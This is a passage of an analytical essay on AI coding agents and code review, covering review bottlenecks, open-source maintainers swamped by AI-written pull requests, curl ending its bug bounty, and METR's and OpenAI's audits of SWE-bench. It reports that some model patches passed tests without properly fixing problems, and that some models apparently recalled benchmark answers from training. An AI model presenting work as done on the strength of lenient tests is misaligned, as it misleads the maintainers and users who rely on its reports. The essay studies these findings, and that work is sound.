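The labour estimates also suggest that reviewers were not mainly short of time. Under the estimated changes, an engineer who codes for 20 hours a week and reviews for 3.2, the mean at Google, would code for 4.5 hours less and review for 1.4 hours more. She could spend some of the remaining three hours or so on the waiting pull requests. If she doesn't, either she has more urgent work or she doesn't know the code well enough to judge the changes. Having her review unfamiliar code anyway would help less, since comments from reviewers new to a piece of code are less often useful, as Czerwonka and colleagues found.

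Woodruff concludes that a firm can't solve the problem by hiring. But new employees can learn a codebase, so hiring can help after a delay. Agents may slow that learning. An engineer who writes a function by hand knows it well enough to review later changes to it, but an engineer who asked an agent to write it may not. In LinearB's telemetry, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, and ETN attributes part of the problem to changes with no clear owner.

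### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further towards release. In the version of 27 May 2026, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and tracked both groups before and after adoption. The 180% increase in commits that Bhati quotes is the cumulative effect of three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches, brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Together, the three raised the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

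For interactive agents alone, they found increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases, according to Kim in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Most of the drop from lines to releases therefore came before any colleague had a change to review, perhaps because of wordier code and discarded work. Review could contribute to the further drop between pull requests and releases, as could testing and decisions about what to release. A count of releases would also miss gains at teams that update a website many times a day without publishing a numbered release.

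Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to "weak links", meaning human tasks that hold back the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that if AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, people use only about 0.25% more of it relative to human effort, because the one is a poor replacement for the other. A textbook production formula with this elasticity, in which the equal weights are invented, shows what follows:

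output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of work that AI speeds up and H is the amount that only people do. Both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H doesn't change, output rises to 1.24. If A rises to 100, output reaches only 1.26. But if A is 2.8 and people also do 30% more of their own work, raising H to 1.3, output is 1.59.

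In Chen and Stratton's simulations of the years to 2031, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year. The figures come from a model in which review holds output back, so they aren't evidence that it does. They are estimates of how much a firm might gain from faster review if the model is right and coding keeps accelerating.

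Producing more software may not lead people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues checked four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. At least for apps, customers' attention may limit usage more than reviewers' time does.

Other evidence suggests delays at the steps around review. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, analysed 28 million automated runs on its own service. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reports that the median team's activity on feature branches, the separate copies in which developers prepare changes, rose by 15% over the year, while activity on the main version fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. CircleCI's data have no comparison group, so they can't show that AI was the cause, but they suggest that failing builds and tests delay some of the additional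 code.

*Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI*, a blog post from Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, places the bottleneck after review. It puts the share of teams that release changes in batches at 92%, and argues that a pile of approved changes awaiting release proves that review isn't the bottleneck. Counting the changes at each stage is a good way for a team to find where work is piling up. But a weekly release delays a change by up to a week without limiting how many changes go out, so a pile of approved changes shows a delay and not necessarily a bottleneck.

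### Slower review and thinner review

At the company with the doubling target, each pull request got less human review, while at the 655 firms people took longer over reviews and devoted more labour to them. Different growth in volume may explain much of this contrast. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of 1.5. Even if its reviewers had started at half their capacity, with 5 pull requests arriving for every 10 they could review, they would have ended with 15.5 arriving for every 15 they could review. The company could not have kept reviewing everything the old way, however long its developers were willing to wait. A firm whose pull requests grow by 36% can still review them all if it accepts a delay. However, the 36% excludes growth that firms without agents also had, so reviewers at some of the 655 firms may have faced a much larger increase.

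The company also had a substitute for human review, an AI system that by April 2026 reviewed about 84% of its pull requests. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, AI reviewers took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae's account of the earlier version, although 80% of the firms had such a tool. The target also gave the company's developers a reason to merge quickly. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most, as Woodruff suggests, but this doesn't distinguish them very well from the company, which kept detailed records too.

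The two studies may also have measured different parts of the same trend. Unreviewed changes have no approval time or review comments, so if a firm merges its easy changes without review, the remaining reviews will take longer on average and draw more comments, even if reviewers behave no differently. At the company, the slowest of the changes with written human comments took longer even as the share of such changes fell. The share of pull requests merged without human review at the 655 firms would show whether the same thing happened there.

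Manual review can also be shallow. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe, according to Inc. Russia. Review had become slower for 38% of them and faster for 25%. While 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they understand only the general intent of the code. The respondents were describing their own workplaces, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

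Light review also happens outside the company. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, quotes a source who said that changes made with no human input and checked only by another AI had been very common at Meta in recent months. In public repositories, Kraishan found that pull requests by GitHub's Copilot each took several human reviews, while for some other agents automated reviews outnumbered human ones.

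Slower review may also be an early stage, after which some firms review changes less thoroughly. The company's waiting times fell in early 2026 as a smaller share of its changes received written comments. Woodruff expects other firms to feel pressure from the 341.4% figure to review less thoroughly too, for instance by letting more changes through automatically. Their time to approval would then fall, as it would if they wrote better tests or made their changes smaller and easier to understand.

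## Open-source maintainers who receive agents' pull requests

When an engineer at a company uses an agent to write code and a colleague reviews it, the company pays for both people's time. In an open-source project, anyone can propose changes, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review them and decide which to merge. Agents have made it much easier for outsiders to produce these changes.

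Agents can turn strangers' pull requests from a benefit into a burden for maintainers, even if each review costs the same as before and every contributor acts sensibly. As an invented example, suppose a merged change is worth $100 to a contributor who wants it on her CV, and writing it takes an hour of her time, worth $75. Sending it makes sense only if the chance of a merge is above 75%, so she reads the project's rules and picks something the maintainers want. If an agent writes the change for $1, sending it makes sense at any chance above 1%. If a review costs the maintainer $50 and a good change is worth $200 to the project, reviewing a stranger's change is worthwhile only when the chance that it is good is above 25%. A contributor with an agent can therefore have good reason to send changes that are not worth reviewing.

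A tidy change with a clear description used to suggest that its author understood the project, because it took work to produce. Now anyone can produce one with a prompt, so maintainers also lose that clue.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of strangers' changes has fallen. Afroz and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), followed 294 repositories and found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than a model based on earlier trends predicted. Maintainers may have become stricter, which would also lower the merge rate.

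### How common the problem is

Maintainers call low-value AI-generated contributions "slop", and some add the word to a pull request's title or labels. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests marked this way in a search of 10,000 popular GitHub repositories. Contributors opened 62 of them in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the monthly number stayed near that level in June and July.

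Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any. Two of them, the AI library Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of the total, and half of the 76 had fewer than five. This is certainly an undercount, because the data leave out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without labelling. Some of the growth may also reflect wider use of the word. Still, the burden seems to fall very unevenly, and maintainers of a typical popular project may hardly notice it.

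The flagged changes were mostly small. The median change added 33 lines, touched two files and drew one comment, and maintainers typically closed it within three days. The changes came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent only one. Maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing a change. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated.

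### What evidence reviewers want

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who review code, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They recruited mainly by emailing developers active in open-source projects, but also through LinkedIn, so some respondents review code at companies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines when an AI-written change deserves a reviewer's time, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence is enough to approve one. Both papers use the same respondents, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

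Few respondents reject AI-written changes on principle. Before they start reading one, 67% want the tests to pass, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review, chosen by 65%, is a vague description that reads as if an AI wrote it. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

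Passing tests is often not enough to get a change approved. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for more explanation. For a refactoring, which reorganises code without being meant to change its behaviour, 52% were likely to accept a person's change and 20% an AI's. For minor clean-up, the figures were 86% and 74%. The lower figures for refactoring make sense, because a clean-up is easy to check by eye, while tests can confirm that behaviour is unchanged only in the cases they cover. In the discount-code example, an agent could rewrite the expiry check, alter what happens on the last evening, and still pass both existing tests. The survey probably overstates the gap between people and AI, because the question about AI always came second and its wording included additional human explanation.

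Respondents most often considered a person's change verified once tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). Only 24% chose this answer for an AI-written change, while 55% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for a person's change. If time ran out while part of the change remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a person's.

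Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents to rank eight review activities by how much time they spend on each, from 1 (most) to 8 (least). The table gives the average ranks.

| Activity | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Checking tests of risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
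| Reading the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Weighing design and ease of maintenance | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Coordinating with other people | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Compared with reviews of a person's change, the largest shifts are that respondents rank reading the description lower and running the code higher. They seem to trust an AI's account of a change less and to look for evidence in the software itself. About 21% said they rewrite part of the difficult logic to check an AI's change, compared with 11% for a person's. The ranks can't show whether reviews take longer overall, because a reviewer who spent twice as long on every activity would give the same ranks.

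Maintainers made writing feedback a lower priority, which may hurt projects later. They write long comments partly to train people who might come back and help. Several respondents said they no longer do this when the sender appears to be passing on a machine's output.

Reviewers may be less strict with AI-written code in practice than they report, especially when it is hard to follow. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept revisions that were wrong.

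### Sorting pull requests by expected effort

If maintainers don't have time to read every change, they could try to predict which ones will take the longest to review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, built from 33,707 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories.

The study counted the reviews and comments on each pull request and labeled the top fifth "high cost". It then trained a model to predict that label from information available when someone opens a pull request: the number of lines added and deleted, the number and types of files changed, the length of the description, and whether the description contains a plan. The model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the change adds more than 300 lines, and adjusts a score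 according to the results. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A project can then rank incoming pull requests by score and handle the highest-scoring ones differently.

Dao and colleagues flagged the 20% of pull requests that their model scored highest, which they call a 20% review budget, and caught 69% of those that took a lot of effort to review. At that rate, if 200 of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, the model would flag 138 of them along with 62 ordinary ones, and miss the other 62. Flagging 200 at random would catch about 40.

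When tested on later pull requests, the model ranked one that took a lot of effort to review above an ordinary one about 96% of the time. This fell to 83% on repositories it had never seen, so a project that adopts a ready-made model can expect a result closer to 83%. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time in the first test and 65% in the second.

The main mistake such a filter would make, beyond the 62 false alarms, is to reject valuable changes that cause a lot of discussion. The model predicts the amount of discussion, not whether the project should want the change. If a valuable new feature draws forty comments before the maintainers merge it, it counts as high-cost, just as a hopeless one with forty comments does. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that necessary large refactorings would be most affected, and suggest exceptions for changes linked to an existing issue.

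The model is also weak on mid-sized changes. Among pull requests of 51 to 124 lines, only 14% of those it ranked in the top fifth required high review effort. Dao and colleagues measure whether a contributor has a plan by searching for words such as "plan:" or "steps:". They recommend quickly rejecting complex changes without a plan, but a contributor who knows the rule can tell the agent to add one, while a careful newcomer may fail the check by explaining her reasoning in other words.

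The filter would also miss most slop. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines, but the median change in Raskin and colleagues' data added 33. A change that small takes little discussion, but a maintainer still has to open it. The discount-code change would also pass, since it is short and touches nothing that looks important. Such a model seems more useful for deciding who reads a change and when than for rejecting it, because maintainers can still merge a change that was wrongly delayed.

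Agents seldom abandoned a pull request after a reviewer asked for changes in the data from Dao and colleagues, although they warn that this happens frequently. Of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback that they checked, 3.8% (about 90) were rejected with no new commit for more than 14 days after the feedback. The rate was 10% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.9% for Devin. This definition excludes forgotten pull requests that are still open, so the true rate may be higher. In many of these cases a person probably lost interest, since most agents do nothing more until someone runs them again.

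### Why agents' pull requests merge faster

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that public projects merge agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion per changed line, which is hard to reconcile with all this caution. Agents' changes may be easier to review, or nobody may be reviewing them. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, AI-labelled changes took longer than others to get from first review to merge.

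In Dao and colleagues' data, projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests within a minute of their being opened. The median change among these was 68 lines, more than anyone can review in that time. About 98% of these pull requests came from Codex. Only someone with permission to change a project can merge into it, so in most of these cases the person who ran the agent probably also merged the result. That person may have read the code before opening the pull request, or may not have read it at all.

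The data in *3100 Opinions* support this explanation. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests; the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Treating her as the author seems more sensible, since she chose the task and may want the result merged.

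More than half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for people's changes. Missing review can therefore explain more of the speed of merging in data from mid-2025 than in later data.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma and colleagues) reports that 61% of the agents' pull requests in its data had no recorded review by a person or an AI. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents' pull requests with people's, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review. In the remaining repositories, the figure for agents works out at 74%. The 61% therefore mostly reflects the projects in which people use agents, many of which review little.

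In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's, but they commented less on agents' changes. Reviewers left about 43 comments per 100 pull requests from agents, compared with 74 per 100 from people. These counts exclude commands to agents and other tools but include remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues and *3100 Opinions* report very different overall levels of review, presumably because they count different things as a review, so comparisons within each dataset are more reliable than comparisons between them.

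Easy tasks explain some of the speed. The changes that projects merged within a minute were about a third smaller than the rest, and 7% of them touched important configuration files, compared with 18% of the others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 Python repositories and found that projects generally merged narrow, well-defined tasks more often than those that required broad knowledge of the code. But a change that is a third smaller should take perhaps a third less time to read, which is too little to explain the difference between hours and seconds.

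Merge rates also differ by agent. Projects in that study merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 38% of Devin's. Codex supplied almost two thirds of the total, so an average across agents mostly reflects Codex. The average merge time mostly reflects people merging work they requested themselves, so it offers little guidance to a maintainer reviewing a stranger's change.

### How curl dealt with AI-written bug reports

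The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had this problem with security reports before most projects had it with pull requests. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described it on his blog for years. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he wrote that AI-written vulnerability reports were hurting and exhausting the team.

A false security report is harder to ignore than an unwanted feature. If the team dismisses a report that turns out to be true, attackers may exploit the flaw on users' machines, so somebody has to investigate even doubtful reports. Since April 2019, curl had also paid for valid security reports through a bug bounty programme. Someone could therefore generate a report in minutes and earn money if it happened to be right, with almost nothing to lose if it was wrong.

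Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He added a form on which reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. He also publicly shamed some offenders, which helped a little.

In January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would stop on 31 January, calling this an attempt to reduce the "terror reporting". It's FOSS reports that the team had already handled 20 submissions that month, and describes a batch in which some reports concerned real bugs but none concerned a security vulnerability. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint about the "serious mental toll" and about reporters who twisted whatever they found into something critical but rarely helped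 to improve curl.

The first three remedies barely changed senders' incentives, because anyone can easily make a false declaration or open a new account. Ending the bounty removed the financial reason to send reports that have only a tiny chance of being right. It also removed the reward for honest researchers, who may now spend their time on projects that pay. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, in which curl said it still valued valid reports.

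Stenberg's slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), dated the day after the bounty ended, credit AI with finding bugs and with improving merged code through review. By then he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have kept these out too, even if curl could have enforced it.

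Most projects that receive unwanted pull requests pay no bounty, so they can't copy curl's solution. The contributor's reward is a merged change on a public profile, and a project can remove that reward only by merging fewer pull requests.

### Accepting or restricting AI contributions

Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

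*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) gives varied examples of the stricter rules. The data-processing project Apache Flink closes pull requests without review if they look AI-generated and unrefined. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires contributors to discuss a change before submitting it. Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, limits each contributor to three open pull requests. PocketBase, a database project, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone except existing collaborators.

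Disclosure rules seem weak on the evidence so far. Contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, although the overall rate could be higher if maintainers are more likely to flag changes whose authors hid it. Limiting the number of pull requests per contributor stops someone from flooding a project, but the typical sender of slop in that study sent only one.

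Asking for a proposal first seems more promising, because it makes unwanted changes less work to reject. Suppose one in ten strangers' changes is worth having and each review costs $50. Reviewing all ten costs $500 for one good change. If maintainers can instead pick out the good one from ten short proposals that cost $5 each to read, they spend $100, half on the proposals and half on one review. The real saving would be smaller, because an agent can write a convincing proposal too. But a paragraph is still enough for maintainers to reject a feature they don't want.

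Every barrier also keeps out some people the project would have wanted, a concern that *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) raises. In a study by Pinto and colleagues, published before coding agents and cited by Rahman and colleagues, casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular projects but made only 1.7% of commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code at first, but it may lose future maintainers, who would do the reviewing.

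The best argument for accepting agents' changes is that the ones maintainers merge seem to be reliable. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human-written ones. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of all the pull requests agents submit, because it covers only merged ones. But it suggests that a project gains little by rejecting a change merely because an agent wrote it. Knowing that an agent wrote a patch also explains only some rejections, since maintainers turn down some patches that pass the tests even when they don't know who wrote them.

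A stranger who only forwards an agent's output gives maintainers little they couldn't get by running the same agent themselves, and then they would know what it had been asked to do. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers can't easily learn for themselves how the software failed on the stranger's machine, or confirm that the fix works there. Stenberg asks for this kind of first-hand knowledge in his rule that nobody should report a bug without understanding it and being able to reproduce it.

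## Patches that pass the tests and are still rejected

In a study dated 10 March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined how often maintainers reject patches that pass every test. It asked maintainers whether they would merge AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies have widely used to compare coding models.

### How the benchmark grades a patch

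SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone resolved with a pull request. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that were not given to the model. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything they cover. A patch counts as correct only if every test in both sets passes.

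Suppose the shop's discount-code flaw were one of these problems. A fail-to-pass test would check that the shop accepts a code entered at 6 p.m. on 30 June in California. A pass-to-pass test would check that it refuses a code that expired last week. A patch that stopped checking expiry dates would pass the first test and fail the second. But a patch that added seven hours to every expiry time would pass both, even though codes would stop working at 11 p.m. in winter, when California is eight hours behind universal time.

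### What the maintainers decided

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 problems, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers were not told which patches came from an AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge.

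Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. For the main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers sometimes disagree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago, so some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated that as the best achievable result and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

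On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These two figures imply that out of 100 attempts, about 42 failed the tests, 35 passed them but did not satisfy the maintainers, and 23 were good enough to merge. The adjustment divides the 23 by 0.68, which raises it to about 33. About 42% of the test-passing patches were therefore unmergeable for reasons other than noise. METR describes this share as roughly half.

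The adjustment is based on only 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the main finding still holds, because the gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of human patches. A maintainer who recognised an old patch from the project's history may also have been more willing to accept it, which would make the gap look too large.

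The gap also varied between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the variation could reflect individual reviewers' standards as much as the projects' standards.

### Why they rejected working patches

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker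 in this area than the Anthropic models.

A better test could catch a patch that doesn't fix the problem, but it would have helped little with many of the code-quality rejections. Two versions of a function can return the same results even if only one follows the project's conventions.

METR helped the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it also gave each model only one attempt. The human patches were the versions that projects had merged, often after a reviewer had asked for changes. A model that received the comment "use our existing helper function" could probably have complied for a few cents. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But someone on the team still has to write the comment and look at the patch again.

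The problems were also small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger changes.

### Agents released since the study

All five models are now old. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes between 90% and 100% of SWE-bench Verified problems at every difficulty level. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models this strong.

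Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress to overcome such gaps quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that if capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 50 minutes when its work was judged by tests, and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. At Becker's rate, later models would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard in 8 to 16 months, after a little under three doublings. But by then they would be passing tests on longer tasks, and the gap between tests and maintainers could be as wide as before. METR's data are too noisy to show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

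The closest thing to a replication is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company that makes Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what a change must do before they would merge it. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainers consider essential. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and an AI grader assesses others, such as readability.

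In one task, the agent has to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output, which the maintainers' criteria rule out. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on screen.

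In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The other six models listed all scored below 30%. A patch can meet every essential requirement and still lose points on minor ones, so the share of patches that maintainers would merge is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

These results suggest that the best agents still often submit changes that a demanding maintainer would send back. They don't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed, because the score doesn't separate patches that fail the tests from patches that fail only on quality. FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than what maintainers apply in everyday work. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, and the company says its checks often exposed subtle edge cases in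 the merged versions. Some human-written code that projects accepted might therefore have scored zero.

### Tests that reject correct patches

METR's study is mostly about false acceptance, where a change passes the tests but a maintainer would not merge it. Tests can also wrongly reject a change that does what the requester asked for.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

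A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can depend on a particular implementation. The issue was a request for diagrams that show the types of variables. The developer who resolved it wrote a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name still fails, because the import fails before any test runs.

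In one example of tests that check too much, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues. The benchmark kept the tests for all three but gave models the description of only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found similar faults in it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

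| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Problems examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Flawed problems found | 82 | 200 (AI agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Flawed problems as a share of the benchmark | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% therefore applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones its model had trouble solving. If every other problem in SWE-bench Verified were sound, the overall error rate would be about 16%. That is still higher than the 5 to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had merged a fix for every issue. A merged fix proves that a problem can be solved, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions.

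METR found fewer false rejections. Its maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, and the older models METR tested probably made more real mistakes. METR also did not choose the 31 patches at random.

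Current scores are hard to explain if OpenAI is right about the 82 flawed problems. Vals AI's figures for Claude Opus 5 work out at about 97% overall, or about 16 failures, so the model must have passed at least 66 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, or the model may have become good at guessing what a project would call a function. OpenAI suspects that models saw the answers in training. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning mentioned an option that was not in the issue but was added in a later version of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite details of some original fixes.

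An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version of the benchmark gives a score of zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better than they are. But readers don't have to take OpenAI's examples on trust. Anyone can check, for instance, that the pylint tests import a name that the issue doesn't mention.

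Both audits probably undercounted lenient tests, which let incomplete work through. In SWE-bench Pro, the agents identified lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Lenient tests are easier to miss because they produce passes, which arouse less suspicion than the failures an unfair test produces. The first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it could not have found a lenient test that every attempt passed. METR's approach was better suited to finding lenient tests because its maintainers read the patches that had passed.

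### What the two errors cost a team

The earlier cost formula gives a rough estimate of what false acceptance costs. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at $20 each, and a team pays $50 to review each attempt that passes the tests. With METR's unadjusted results, the team reviews 58 patches and merges 23, at a cost of ($2,000 + $2,900)/23, or about $213 per merged change. If the tests had caught the 35 patches that the maintainers rejected, the cost would have been about $137. Reviewing those patches adds about $76 per merged change, although the team could get some of them merged by asking for revisions.

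Without review, all 58 patches go in. The team saves $2,900, but a single $5,000 defect among the 35 patches the maintainers objected to would cost more than that. Many of the 35 would probably do no immediate harm, because the maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. Others didn't fix the problem, and customers would find that out after release.

A change can also break nothing and still be useless. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agent-written changes meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement under the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a change also passed on the old code. This is reasonable, because a faster function should return the same results as before, but it means those tests could show only that the change had broken nothing they covered,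 not that it had made the software faster.

Accepting faulty changes also leads to follow-up repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same repositories. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would. The same agent supplied 70% of the fixes, which reduces the repair work for people, but somebody had to notice each fault first. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage for agents when they compared bugs in merged changes, so it is uncertain how much extra repair work agents' changes create.

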